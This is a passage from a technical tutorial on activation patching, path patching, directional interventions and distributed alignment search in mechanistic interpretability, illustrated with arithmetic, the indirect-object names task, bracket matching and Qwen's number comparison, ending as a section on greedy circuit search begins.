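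Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason using indirect object identification, a common task in patching research. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, name mover heads copy the answer from the earlier mention of Mary, and S-Inhibition heads reduce their attention to John, the repeated name. On ordinary prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After token replacement, they showed the same pattern with the names swapped. After noise, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

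Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-Inhibition heads. This recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise apparently disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information about the name, although Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

In an appendix, they tested arithmetic by giving GPT-J two solved problems followed by an unsolved one, with operands up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, then patched one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, token replacement now gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. So one can't correct for noise by assuming that it always exaggerates the peak.

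Token replacement is the better default for mathematical data, where it is rarely difficult. Unlike noise, it also gives the second prompt its own correct answer, which is necessary for predictions such as 88.

Some researchers overwrite an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts instead of using a donor run. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that both take the network too far from states that actually occur. For example, if a network places the digits on a circle, their average is the centre of the circle, which represents no digit.

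The choice of token to replace matters too, because a patch can only reveal sites whose activations differ between the runs. Changing 42 to 47 traces the units digit and everything that depends on it, but doesn't show where the network holds the 3 of 36. In the names task, Zhang and Nanda missed two of the three name movers when they replaced the second mention of John, but found all three when they replaced the first mentions of both names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring and a wide variety of changes for confirming a finished hypothesis.

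### Choosing a metric

Measuring success by the probability of the correct answer can hide components that work against that answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the names task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the two heads using probability, but both using the logit difference.

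The change in probability also depends strongly on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The metric in an earlier study of arithmetic by Stolfo and colleagues made this worse by dividing the rise in the donor answer's probability by its probability in the recipient run. If that probability starts at 0.001, raising it to 0.02 scores 19 on this part of the metric, and raising it to 0.2 scores 199. Zhang and Nanda replicated the very pronounced peak that Stolfo and colleagues had reported and traced it to the tiny denominator.

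Both guides recommend the logit difference. Because the logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, the components' contributions to a logit difference roughly add up. The difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that favours numbers in general.

But a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the computation. Suppose the recipient run gives 78 a logit of 10 and 83 a logit of 7, and a patch that breaks the computation lowers both to 5. The logit difference rises from −3 to 0. If the donor run's logit difference is 4, the normalised effect is 3/7, or 0.43, although the patch transferred nothing. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the logit of 83 fell. Accuracy, by contrast, misses any change too small to alter the top answer, so it is more useful for confirming a hypothesis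 than for finding one.

### How large a site

A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one attention head or MLP, a single neuron, or only some directions within an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) does this for off-by-one addition, in which every solved example in the prompt gives an answer one more than the true sum. Patching Gemma-2 9B by token and by head first showed roughly which layers and positions mattered, and finer experiments followed.

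Coarse patches are easy to overinterpret. For example, Yan's patches of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B show by which layer the information that determines the answer has reached the final position, but not where the model computed it. Patching the output of a single component can also mislead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component may appear critical because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier ones.

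Some studies patch several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching such a window with the sum of the effects of patching its layers separately. The peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the joint patch may stop the recipient's information from flowing between them. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole rather than to any single layer in it.

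An ordinary patch also changes everything downstream of the site. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates this with a component A that affects B both directly and through C, so patching A measures the two effects combined. In an addition network, A might be a head that copies the units digits, C an MLP that turns them into a carry, and B a later MLP that forms the answer.

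Path patching isolates the direct connection from one component, A, to a later one, B. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can subtract A's contribution from B's input in the recipient run and add A's contribution from the donor run. Component C, which lies between A and B, still receives A's output from the recipient run. If B's output changes, B uses A's output directly. If it changes only when C also receives A's output from the donor run, the effect passes through C.

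Attention allows two further interventions. Researchers can block one position from attending to another by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero and increases the remaining weights in proportion. This shows whether the connection matters. They can instead leave the connection open and replace the keys and values that travel along it, which can also show what information it carries. Darade and Thorat did both in their base-digit networks. They blocked the output positions from attending to one prompt token, and in a separate experiment gave these positions the donor's keys and values for that token without changing the token's residual stream.

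### Why restoring and removing disagree

Patching can make a site look essential in one direction and irrelevant in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with AND and OR gates, and the same carry computation can behave like either. For example, one site might supply the first number's units digit to that computation and another site the second's. The prompt 42+33 has no carry, while 46+37 and 48+39 each have one.

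| Patch | Pair 42+33 and 46+37 | Pair 42+33 and 48+39 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the first units digit of the carry prompt into 42+33 | 6+3=9, still no carry | 8+3=11, carry appears |
| Put its second units digit into 42+33 | 2+7=9, still no carry | 2+9=11, carry appears |
| Put the 2 of 42 into the carry prompt | 2+7=9, carry disappears | 2+9=11, carry stays |
| Put the 3 of 33 into the carry prompt | 6+3=9, carry disappears | 8+3=11, carry stays |

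With 46+37, the carry needs both digits, as in an AND gate. Restoring either site alone has no effect, so a researcher who only restores will miss both sites, while removing either one reveals its role. With 48+39, one large digit is enough to produce the carry, as in an OR gate, so restoring one site at a time reveals both and removing one at a time reveals neither. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prompts.

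Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turned this into a measurable quantity. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the network runs on prompt x but the site holds its activation from prompt m, with c for clean and r for corrupted. Restoring measures Y(r, c) − Y(r, r), and removing measures Y(c, c) − Y(c, r). The second minus the first is the interaction

$$\text{INT} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,r) - Y(r,c) + Y(r,r)$$

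If Y is 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, INT is 1 in the AND case and −1 in the OR case. INT is zero when everything after the site is linear. For smooth networks, it is provably bounded by the product of how far the patch moves the site, how far the change of prompt moves the rest of the stream, and how curved the later computation is.

Similar prompts should therefore give similar results in both directions, and they did for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where one word changes from singular to plural. The two directions ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was lower for completing "from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year, at 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda had tested only restoring and left the comparison to later work, so we cannot tell from their results which heads they would have found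 by removal.

Language models often contain backup components, which act as OR gates by taking over when a main component fails. In the names task, restoring one name mover head raised the logit difference by 2.58, while removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Removing another head lowered it by 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 once the name movers were disabled. Backups usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they make up for 70% of the main component's effect, which would leave 30% visible.

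A model can also undo a patch by recomputing the original value. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes experiments on Ouro, a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. A patch to the part of the activation that encodes the answer produced the donor's digit in 90% of pairs when applied after the third pass, but in only 33% when applied after the second. In about two thirds of pairs patched after the second pass, the later passes restored the original digit.

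The same experiments show how a finished answer can hide an earlier step. Patching the intermediate sum a+b changed the output in the predicted way in only 0.3% of cases, but the answer was already present at the site and could have overridden the patch. The researchers repeated the test with the answer removed and again found no clear effect. This second test was weak because removing the answer was enough to change the digit in about 68% of pairs.

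An effect measured at one site may also change when another site changes. In the AND column of the table, the second digit has no effect when the first is small but decides the result when the first is large. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally can't reveal this, because the later site recomputes its output whenever the earlier one changes. The researcher needs two more runs with the earlier site changed, one holding the later site at its original output and the other setting it to the donor's output. The researcher then combines the four outputs in an expression of the same form as INT.

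Kadu and colleagues tried this on S-Inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. In the median case, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a name mover's output by only 2.62% of its typical size, although individual combinations deviated by more. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change. These results don't contradict the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because Kadu and colleagues held the name mover's output fixed. S-Inhibition heads are thought to act mainly by changing that output, so the experiment excluded their main route of influence.

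### States that no input produces

Patching a carry into 42+36 creates a state that no addition problem can produce, since 2+6 never carries. The experiment is useful because column addition still gives a definite answer, 88. But a network that computes the units digit and the carry together might output anything in this state, and a strange answer would be hard to interpret.

The difficulty is greater when the inputs themselves obey a mathematical constraint. Konda's networks predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1, where the rank is roughly the number of independent ways to generate infinitely many rational solutions. They read 128 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈. The entries at prime positions are the traces of Frobenius, and these determine the rest. In particular,

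$$a_{mn} = a_m a_n$$

whenever m and n have no common factor. Suppose that the recipient has a₂ = −1 and a₃₁ = 4, so that a₆₂ = −4. If a patch at position 31 brings in a donor value of −6, then a₆₂ should be 6, but it is still −4. The entries a₉₃ and a₁₂₄ are out of date too. No elliptic curve has this sequence.

The contradiction matters only if the network uses composite positions. In that case, it receives conflicting evidence about a₃₁, and the measured effect may be too small. Patching positions 31, 62, 93 and 124 together would remove the conflict, but the experiment would still be less clear than the one with 88, because nobody knows in advance what rank the hybrid should have.

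Unnatural states can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts and became active only when an intervention pushed later activations outside their usual range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

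When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard measures of how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a hidden pathway. The patched activations in these cases tended to lie closer to ordinary ones than those in genuine successes did. Checking later activations for neurons outside their normal range worked much better, except when the pathway kept every neuron within its range.

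In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neuron activations outside their normal range. Ordinary patches between similar prompts therefore probably avoid this problem, though the check would miss unnatural combinations of activations that are each within their normal range.

A simpler safeguard is to patch a control position as well. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patching at two neighbouring positions in Gemma 3 changed the activations by similar amounts, but only one of the patches strongly affected the model's stated confidence. General disruption from patching would not explain that difference.

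### Small effects and missing error bars

In Konda's study, the largest effect of patching a single position was 0.034, averaged over 200 pairs of curves, and the ten largest effects add up to about 0.20. The information that separates the two ranks is evidently spread over many positions, and a small effect at one of them doesn't show that the network can work without that kind of information. Patching groups of positions, such as all primes below 20 with their multiples, would be more informative, though a group's effect may differ from the sum of its members' effects because positions can interact.

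Small effects also need error bars, and Konda gives none for them. The second-largest effect was 0.031. If effects varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, each average over 200 pairs would have a standard error of 0.1/√200, or about 0.007, and a difference of 0.003 could easily be chance. Since every position uses the same pairs, the best way to compare two positions is to compute the difference between their effects for each pair, then find the standard error of the mean of those differences.

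*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching result as an average over a population of intervention tests, so the result depends on which tests are sampled. Pairs that share a donor or a prompt are not independent, so researchers who compute an interval by resampling should resample whole prompts. For networks trained from scratch, the variation between seeds also matters, and Darade and Thorat report intervals across their three seeds.

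*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a patching experiment with 95% intervals. The researchers patched in activations from problems with the opposite carry, then subtracted the effect of patching in an activation from the same problem to remove any disturbance caused by the patch itself. They also exchanged activations between two training stages of a model to see whether the later stage encoded the carry differently. The relevant interaction at layer 27 was −0.025 on a log-probability scale, with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.030. There was no sign of a change, but with only 15 problem pairs the experiment could have missed a small one.

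### Gradient estimates

Exact patching needs one run per site, which becomes expensive for individual neurons in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the logit difference in the recipient run:

$$LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}} \approx \left(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial h}$$

A gradient-based estimate of patch effects needs only the two ordinary runs and one backward pass. It assumes that the output changes linearly between the two activations. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) found that gradients predicted patch effects across layers and positions in GPT-2-style models, but that the linear behaviour held only within a limited range.

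A carry shows how badly the estimate can fail outside that range. Two neurons can compute the carry from the sum s of the units digits as

$$c = \max(0, s-9) - \max(0, s-10)$$

For 42+36, s is 8. Both terms are zero and stay zero when s changes slightly, so the gradient and the estimated effect of patching s are both zero. But replacing 8 with the donor's 13 changes the carry from 0 to 1. The estimate is also zero if donor and recipient are swapped, because at 13 the terms are 4 and 3, and a small change in s raises or lowers both equally.

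Sun and colleagues transplant weights rather than activations between two versions of a model. They screen components with a gradient score, then check the leading candidates by exact replacement. This removes false positives but cannot recover a site that the gradient missed. For thresholds like the carry, it is safer to also patch a random sample of low-scoring sites exactly. Moving an activation a tenth of the way towards the donor, then half, then all the way shows whether the effect grows in proportion to the change.

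## Changing one direction instead of a whole activation

Patching the residual stream at the = position of 36+27= replaces everything stored there, which may include the carry, the digits and part of the answer. A linear probe for the carry identifies a single direction in the activation. Researchers can combine the two methods by changing the activation only along the probe's direction. If the answer changes as it would with a different carry, the network probably uses the carry information along that direction.

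### Removing and replacing a value

Let v be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The dot product v·h measures how far the activation h extends along v. Subtracting that part removes it:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

To insert the value from a donor run instead, the researcher adds the difference between the two runs along v:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then v·h = 2. Removing the component of h along v gives (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0. If the donor activation is (5, 0), its dot product with v is 3, and replacing the component of h along v with the donor's gives (2.6, 1.8). Both operations leave the part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

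Some quantities need several directions. A digit on a circle needs two, for instance. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the formulas become

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h + UU^{\top}(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

The number of columns is the rank of the intervention. When the rank equals the length of the activation, replacement is ordinary activation patching.

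Unlike replacement, removal sets the value along v to zero, which may not be neutral. If activations extend 1 unit along v without a carry and 3 units with one, setting the value to 0 may affect later layers in the same way as an especially clear case of no carry. Using the average, about 2, would be safer. Both interventions can also miss part of a quantity. If a network stores the carry in more than one direction, a new probe may still detect the recipient's carry after either intervention. Researchers therefore often repeat a removal with a new probe, but every round also deletes unrelated information.

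### Early results from removal

In amnesic probing, researchers remove what a probe has found and then measure the network's performance. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, applied this method to a small transformer that adds two seven-bit binary numbers. They suspected that the network converts the bits into magnitudes, adds these, and converts the result back into bits. A linear regression on the activations of the decoder's third layer predicted the sum with a typical error of only 0.28. They removed the regression's direction, repeated the procedure once, and let the network continue. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%. Removing the same amount in random directions left accuracy at 100%.

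The network clearly depends on something in the removed directions, but that need not be the sum as a magnitude. The sum is a linear function of the input bits, so a regression can recover it exactly from copies of those bits, even if the network hasn't added them. Removing the direction the regression finds would mainly damage the highest bits, which have the largest weights, so a network that adds bit by bit would also fail. The final accuracy is also lower than the 0.4% expected from guessing among the 255 possible sums, which suggests that the removal disturbed the network in ways beyond deleting one quantity.

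In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to match brackets of 20 to 40 types. They looked for the top of the stack, which is the last unmatched opening bracket and determines the correct closing bracket. They also looked for the nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

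All three quantities were decodable to some degree. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The interventions gave very different results, measured by accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners:

- Removing the depth direction cost nothing in the four harder versions of the task.
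- Removing a two-dimensional subspace for distance cost nothing either, whereas removing two random dimensions cost 20 percentage points. With eight dimensions, the losses were 1.5 and 48.5 points.
- Blocking the second layer's attention to the top of the stack cost 96.7 points. Blocking a random connection cost 1.4.

The networks therefore rely on that attention connection, although Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can match brackets without one. Patching also supports this reliance. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, then restored the activations at the closing position. Restoring them before the second attention layer had no effect, while restoring them afterwards corrected every answer. In one further training run, the network relied on the first layer instead.

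The evidence that the networks ignore depth and distance is weaker. The researchers tested these by removing a direction from the residual stream, whereas they tested the top of the stack by blocking attention. When they removed the direction for the top of the stack instead, the effect was much smaller. But they had trained the probes on the stream after the last layer, which must contain the type of the open bracket for the network to output the matching one, so the removal was probably incomplete. The removals for depth and distance may have been incomplete too. The distance probe was also poor, with an R² of −0.17 on ordinary test strings.

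A further experiment suggests that the removed directions do matter earlier in the network. Removing 8 to 32 of them from the queries and keys lowered the attention weight on the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these directions help steer attention. But they report no comparison with random subspaces here, and removing random subspaces of the same size from the residual stream had done great damage.

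A probe's direction can also combine parts that the network uses with parts it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found an example outside mathematics in a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer "True" or "False". They split the model's activations into thousands of simpler directions, called features, and removed 23 at a time. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's output changed 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for features important only to the probe and 1.0% for random features.

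### Learning a direction from its effects

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction that best controls the answer, whereas a probe learns the one that best predicts a quantity. DAS needs an algorithm for computing what the answer should be after each patch. For example, column addition gives 88 for the recipient 42+36= when it uses the carry from the donor 27+36=, so the patch succeeds if the network outputs 88.

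The share of successful patches is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{network's patched answer}_i = \text{algorithm's answer}_i\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an IIA of 100% means the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions performed. This conclusion does not extend to other interventions.

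IIA depends on the choice of pairs. If donors and recipients are random sums, about half of the pairs have the same carry from the units column, and for those pairs the correct answer after the patch is the recipient's original answer. A patch that does nothing would therefore have an IIA of about 50%. Using only pairs with different carries lowers that baseline to zero.

DAS works as follows:

1. Choose a site and the number of directions, and start with random directions U.
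2. For many pairs of prompts, use the algorithm to compute the answer that the patched network should give.
3. Patch along U and measure the probability that the network gives this answer.
4. Adjust U to raise the probability, without changing the network's own weights, and repeat.
5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

IIA only changes when an answer flips, so it provides no gradient to follow. DAS therefore minimises a smooth substitute, where yᵢ is the algorithm's answer for pair i:

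$$\mathcal{L}(U) = -\sum_i \log p\left(y_i \mid \text{recipient } i \text{ patched along } U \text{ from donor } i\right)$$

### How Qwen compares two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used both DAS and simpler methods to study how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model, completes prompts like "The maximum of 12 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of distinct two-digit numbers.

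Hindupur and colleagues found that single straight directions were enough to control the model's answer when it compared numbers, even though its activations for different numbers lie along a curve, as they do on GPT-J's number helix.

In a typical experiment, the donor prompt contains 99 and 61, and the recipient prompt contains 12 and 61. The model normally outputs 61 for the recipient. After a successful patch, it outputs 12 rather than 99, so the patch has not transferred the donor's answer. The model seems to determine which position holds the larger number and then copy the number in that position. The patch changes which position the model copies from, so it copies the recipient's 12.

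The researchers traced the comparison through three layers:

- In layer 13, a direction u at the first number's position encodes its size. The value along u rises roughly with the logarithm of the number.
- In layer 14, one attention head (number 14) reads from the first number while the model processes the second, whatever the first number is. It copies the first number's size to the second number's position, where it lies along a new direction, v₁.
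- The size of the second number lies along another direction there, v₂. The residual stream adds the two contributions, so the pair becomes a point in a plane. A straight line in this plane separates the cases in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.
- The MLPs of layers 14 and 15 make the comparison, and a single direction after layer 15 encodes the result.

The table gives the IIA, judged by the first digit of the answer, for 400 new pairs of prompts. In each pair, the donor and recipient differ in only one number.

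| What the researchers patched | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94% | – |
| Whole activation in layer 13, at the first number | 7% | – |
| v₁, in the copying head's output | 46% | 0% |
| v₂, in layer 13 at the second number | 0% | 79% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, before the MLP of layer 14 | 81% | 95% |
| Whole activation after layer 14, at the second number | 83% | 99% |

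Patching the plane, which has 2 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, works almost as well as patching the whole activation and is more precise. With 71 and 89 in the donor and 71 and 52 in the recipient, patching the whole layer 13 activation at the second number produced 59, which combines the first digit of 52 with the last digit of 89. Patching only v₂ produced 52. When the researchers scored complete numbers and the second number differed, the IIA for the whole activation after layer 14 fell from 99% to 12%, while the plane's stayed at 94%.

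To find the neurons that make the comparison, Hindupur and colleagues ranked all 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs by a gradient estimate of their effect. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did. The layer 14 neurons respond to limited ranges of numbers. Some mark a range, and others compare the two numbers within a range. The layer 15 neurons combine these local results and respond positively whenever the second number is larger. Patching the plane was much less effective when the researchers held the twelve neurons at their original values.

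When the prompt contains three numbers, the model appears to record at each number whether it is the largest so far. An attention head in layer 20 then collects these records at the end of the prompt. The evidence for this is weaker, because patches at the third number rarely changed the answer when the first or second number differed. Hindupur and colleagues therefore had to measure shifts in the logits instead.

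The study shows that a model can represent numbers on a curve and still use only a straight component of it for one task. It does not show that Qwen makes no use of the curve in other tasks, such as addition. The patching experiments used only numbers with different first digits, so they don't test how the model handles pairs such as 47 and 43. As Hindupur and colleagues note, the experiments show that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, but not that the directions are necessary.

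### The dispute over dormant pathways

A patch along one direction can change the answer through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units and computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The third unit contains x and passes it to the output. The first unit also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

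Suppose x is 1 in the recipient and 5 in the donor, and a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor's value along v exceeds the recipient's by 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output. The difference along v came entirely from the disconnected unit, but the patch also changed the dormant unit, which affects the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v carries x.

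This can easily happen in the MLPs of language models. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that controls which of two names the model predicts in the indirect object task, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They then removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched again. For comparison, they did the same with a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, treating the part that the name mover heads can read as connected.

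The table gives the reduction in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part of the direction only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The effect in the MLP depends mostly on the disconnected part, and it disappears when the whole activation is replaced. The effect in the residual stream survives both tests. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in many MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found an even stronger misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

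Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object that these are real facts about the network's geometry rather than illusions. Inputs normally cause some variation in disconnected directions, so a good explanation may include them. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the copying network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using that part in the replacement formula raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

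This calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. With the vector rescaled, the output is 5. The misleading direction then also passes the test, because the network has only one output and both directions have the same connected part after rescaling. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this case, because rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the correct one.

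Wu and colleagues raise two other objections, both about the experiments. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in logits still matters, since several components may contribute to one answer. In a second task, about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may just make the model repeat the donor's answer and do nothing more general.

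The two groups largely agree about the names task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups still disagree about what an explanation should include. For a researcher who wants to know what the network does on ordinary inputs, a route that only the patch activates is the wrong explanation, even if it reveals something about the network's geometry.

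### Maps that are too flexible

DAS can be described as rotating the activation, exchanging some of its coordinates with the donor's, and rotating it back. Some networks may store information in ways that no rotation can isolate, so it is tempting to replace the rotation with a more flexible map φ that can also be reversed:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{exchange}(\varphi(h),\ \varphi(h_{\text{donor}}))\big)$$

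Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is meaningless if the map is unrestricted, because every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it. They assumed that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and has some activation that leads to each possible answer, and that the network has enough neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

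For example, if every prompt produces a different activation, φ can encode the prompt's carry in one coordinate and its identity in the others. Replacing the carry coordinate of 42+36= with that of 27+36= gives the combination "42+36 with a carry". No real prompt produces this combination, so the reverse map can send it anywhere, including to an activation that makes the network answer 88. Column addition then passes the test perfectly even if the network never computes a carry. If φ is a rotation, the two original activations determine where the combination ends up, so the reverse map can't send it to an arbitrary activation.

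The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps and tested them on new data. On the names task, these maps reached an IIA of 100% in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model they tried, rotations came close to 100% only after the model was trained, and their IIA followed the model's accuracy. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, a nonlinear map exceeded 80% IIA before the network had learned anything.

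Nonlinear maps also removed differences in IIA between layers. In the trained small network, IIA with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant quantities were harder to access there. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. For one algorithm, which copies the first input before computing the answer, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

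Nonlinear probes have a similar problem. Restricting the map to rotations prevents the worst cases, but DAS may then miss a quantity that the network doesn't store in a linear subspace. There is no agreed way to decide how flexible the map should be.

### Precautions

DAS needs many training pairs and separate test pairs. With 16 training examples, Hindupur and colleagues found a direction that reached an IIA of 100% on those examples but only 69% on new ones, so they used 128. They also retrained u from another random start and obtained almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. For three-digit numbers the similarity was 0.82, so that direction is less certain.

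The same procedure should fail on an untrained copy of the network. It should also do worse with random subspaces of the same dimension, although random directions are a weak control if activations hardly vary along them. Repeating the procedure with a false variable, such as a carry computed from renumbered digits, tests whether the learned map could have made any algorithm fit.

A learned direction may control the answer without encoding the intended quantity. When Hindupur and colleagues trained a direction for the second number, the direction partly encoded the result of the comparison. They therefore took v₂ from the main direction of variation in the activations, which does not depend on the answer. A learned direction is worth checking by plotting the value along it against the intended quantity.

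Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it. In the names task, they studied a residual stream direction that the S-Inhibition heads wrote to. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name mover heads' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

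Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation is an easy check, and it casts doubt on u. Patching u changed the answer in 94% of cases, but patching the whole activation did so in only 7%. The rest of the donor's activation may interfere with the effect of u, or u may work partly through a route that is normally dormant. Patching the residual stream is a weaker safeguard against misleading results here than at the end of the prompt, because the first number occupies two tokens and later positions can read from both. Patching everything except u would show whether the rest of the activation counteracts it. The evidence for the plane of v₁ and v₂ is stronger, because patching it gives results close to those for the whole activation, whichever number differs.

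## Assembling components into a circuit and checking it

Patching one component at a time measures each component's effect on the answer. For 36+27=, it might identify two attention heads that bring the units digits to the = position and three MLPs, but it doesn't show whether these five components are enough to add the numbers. Researchers therefore combine components into a circuit, a subset of the network that they claim produces the behaviour, and test it as a whole by patching everything outside it.

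### Three criteria

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small performs the names task with a circuit of 26 attention heads in 7 groups. They tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and the results supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), van Breda and Acar write these three criteria as inequalities. In these, A(M) is the accuracy of the full model, A(M_C) is its accuracy when only the circuit C stays intact, and A(M₋C) is its accuracy when only C is patched.

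A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the full model does:

$$\lvert A(M_C) - A(M) \rvert \le \delta_f$$

It is complete if the rest of the network cannot do the task without it:

$$A(M_{-C}) \le \delta_c$$

And it is minimal if removing any single component c from it does noticeable damage:

$$A(M) - A(M_{C \setminus c}) \ge \delta_f \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

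This completeness test is weak when a network has backups. Suppose heads A and B can each bring the carry to the last position without the other, and a single MLP then forms the answer. The circuit of A and the MLP is faithful and minimal. It also passes the completeness test despite omitting B, because patching the circuit out of the model removes the MLP, which the model needs. A stricter test removes only A, from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then fails while the full model still adds correctly, which shows that the circuit is missing a component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to search in both patching directions, restoring and removing, and combine the results.

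### Greedy search and its dependence on order

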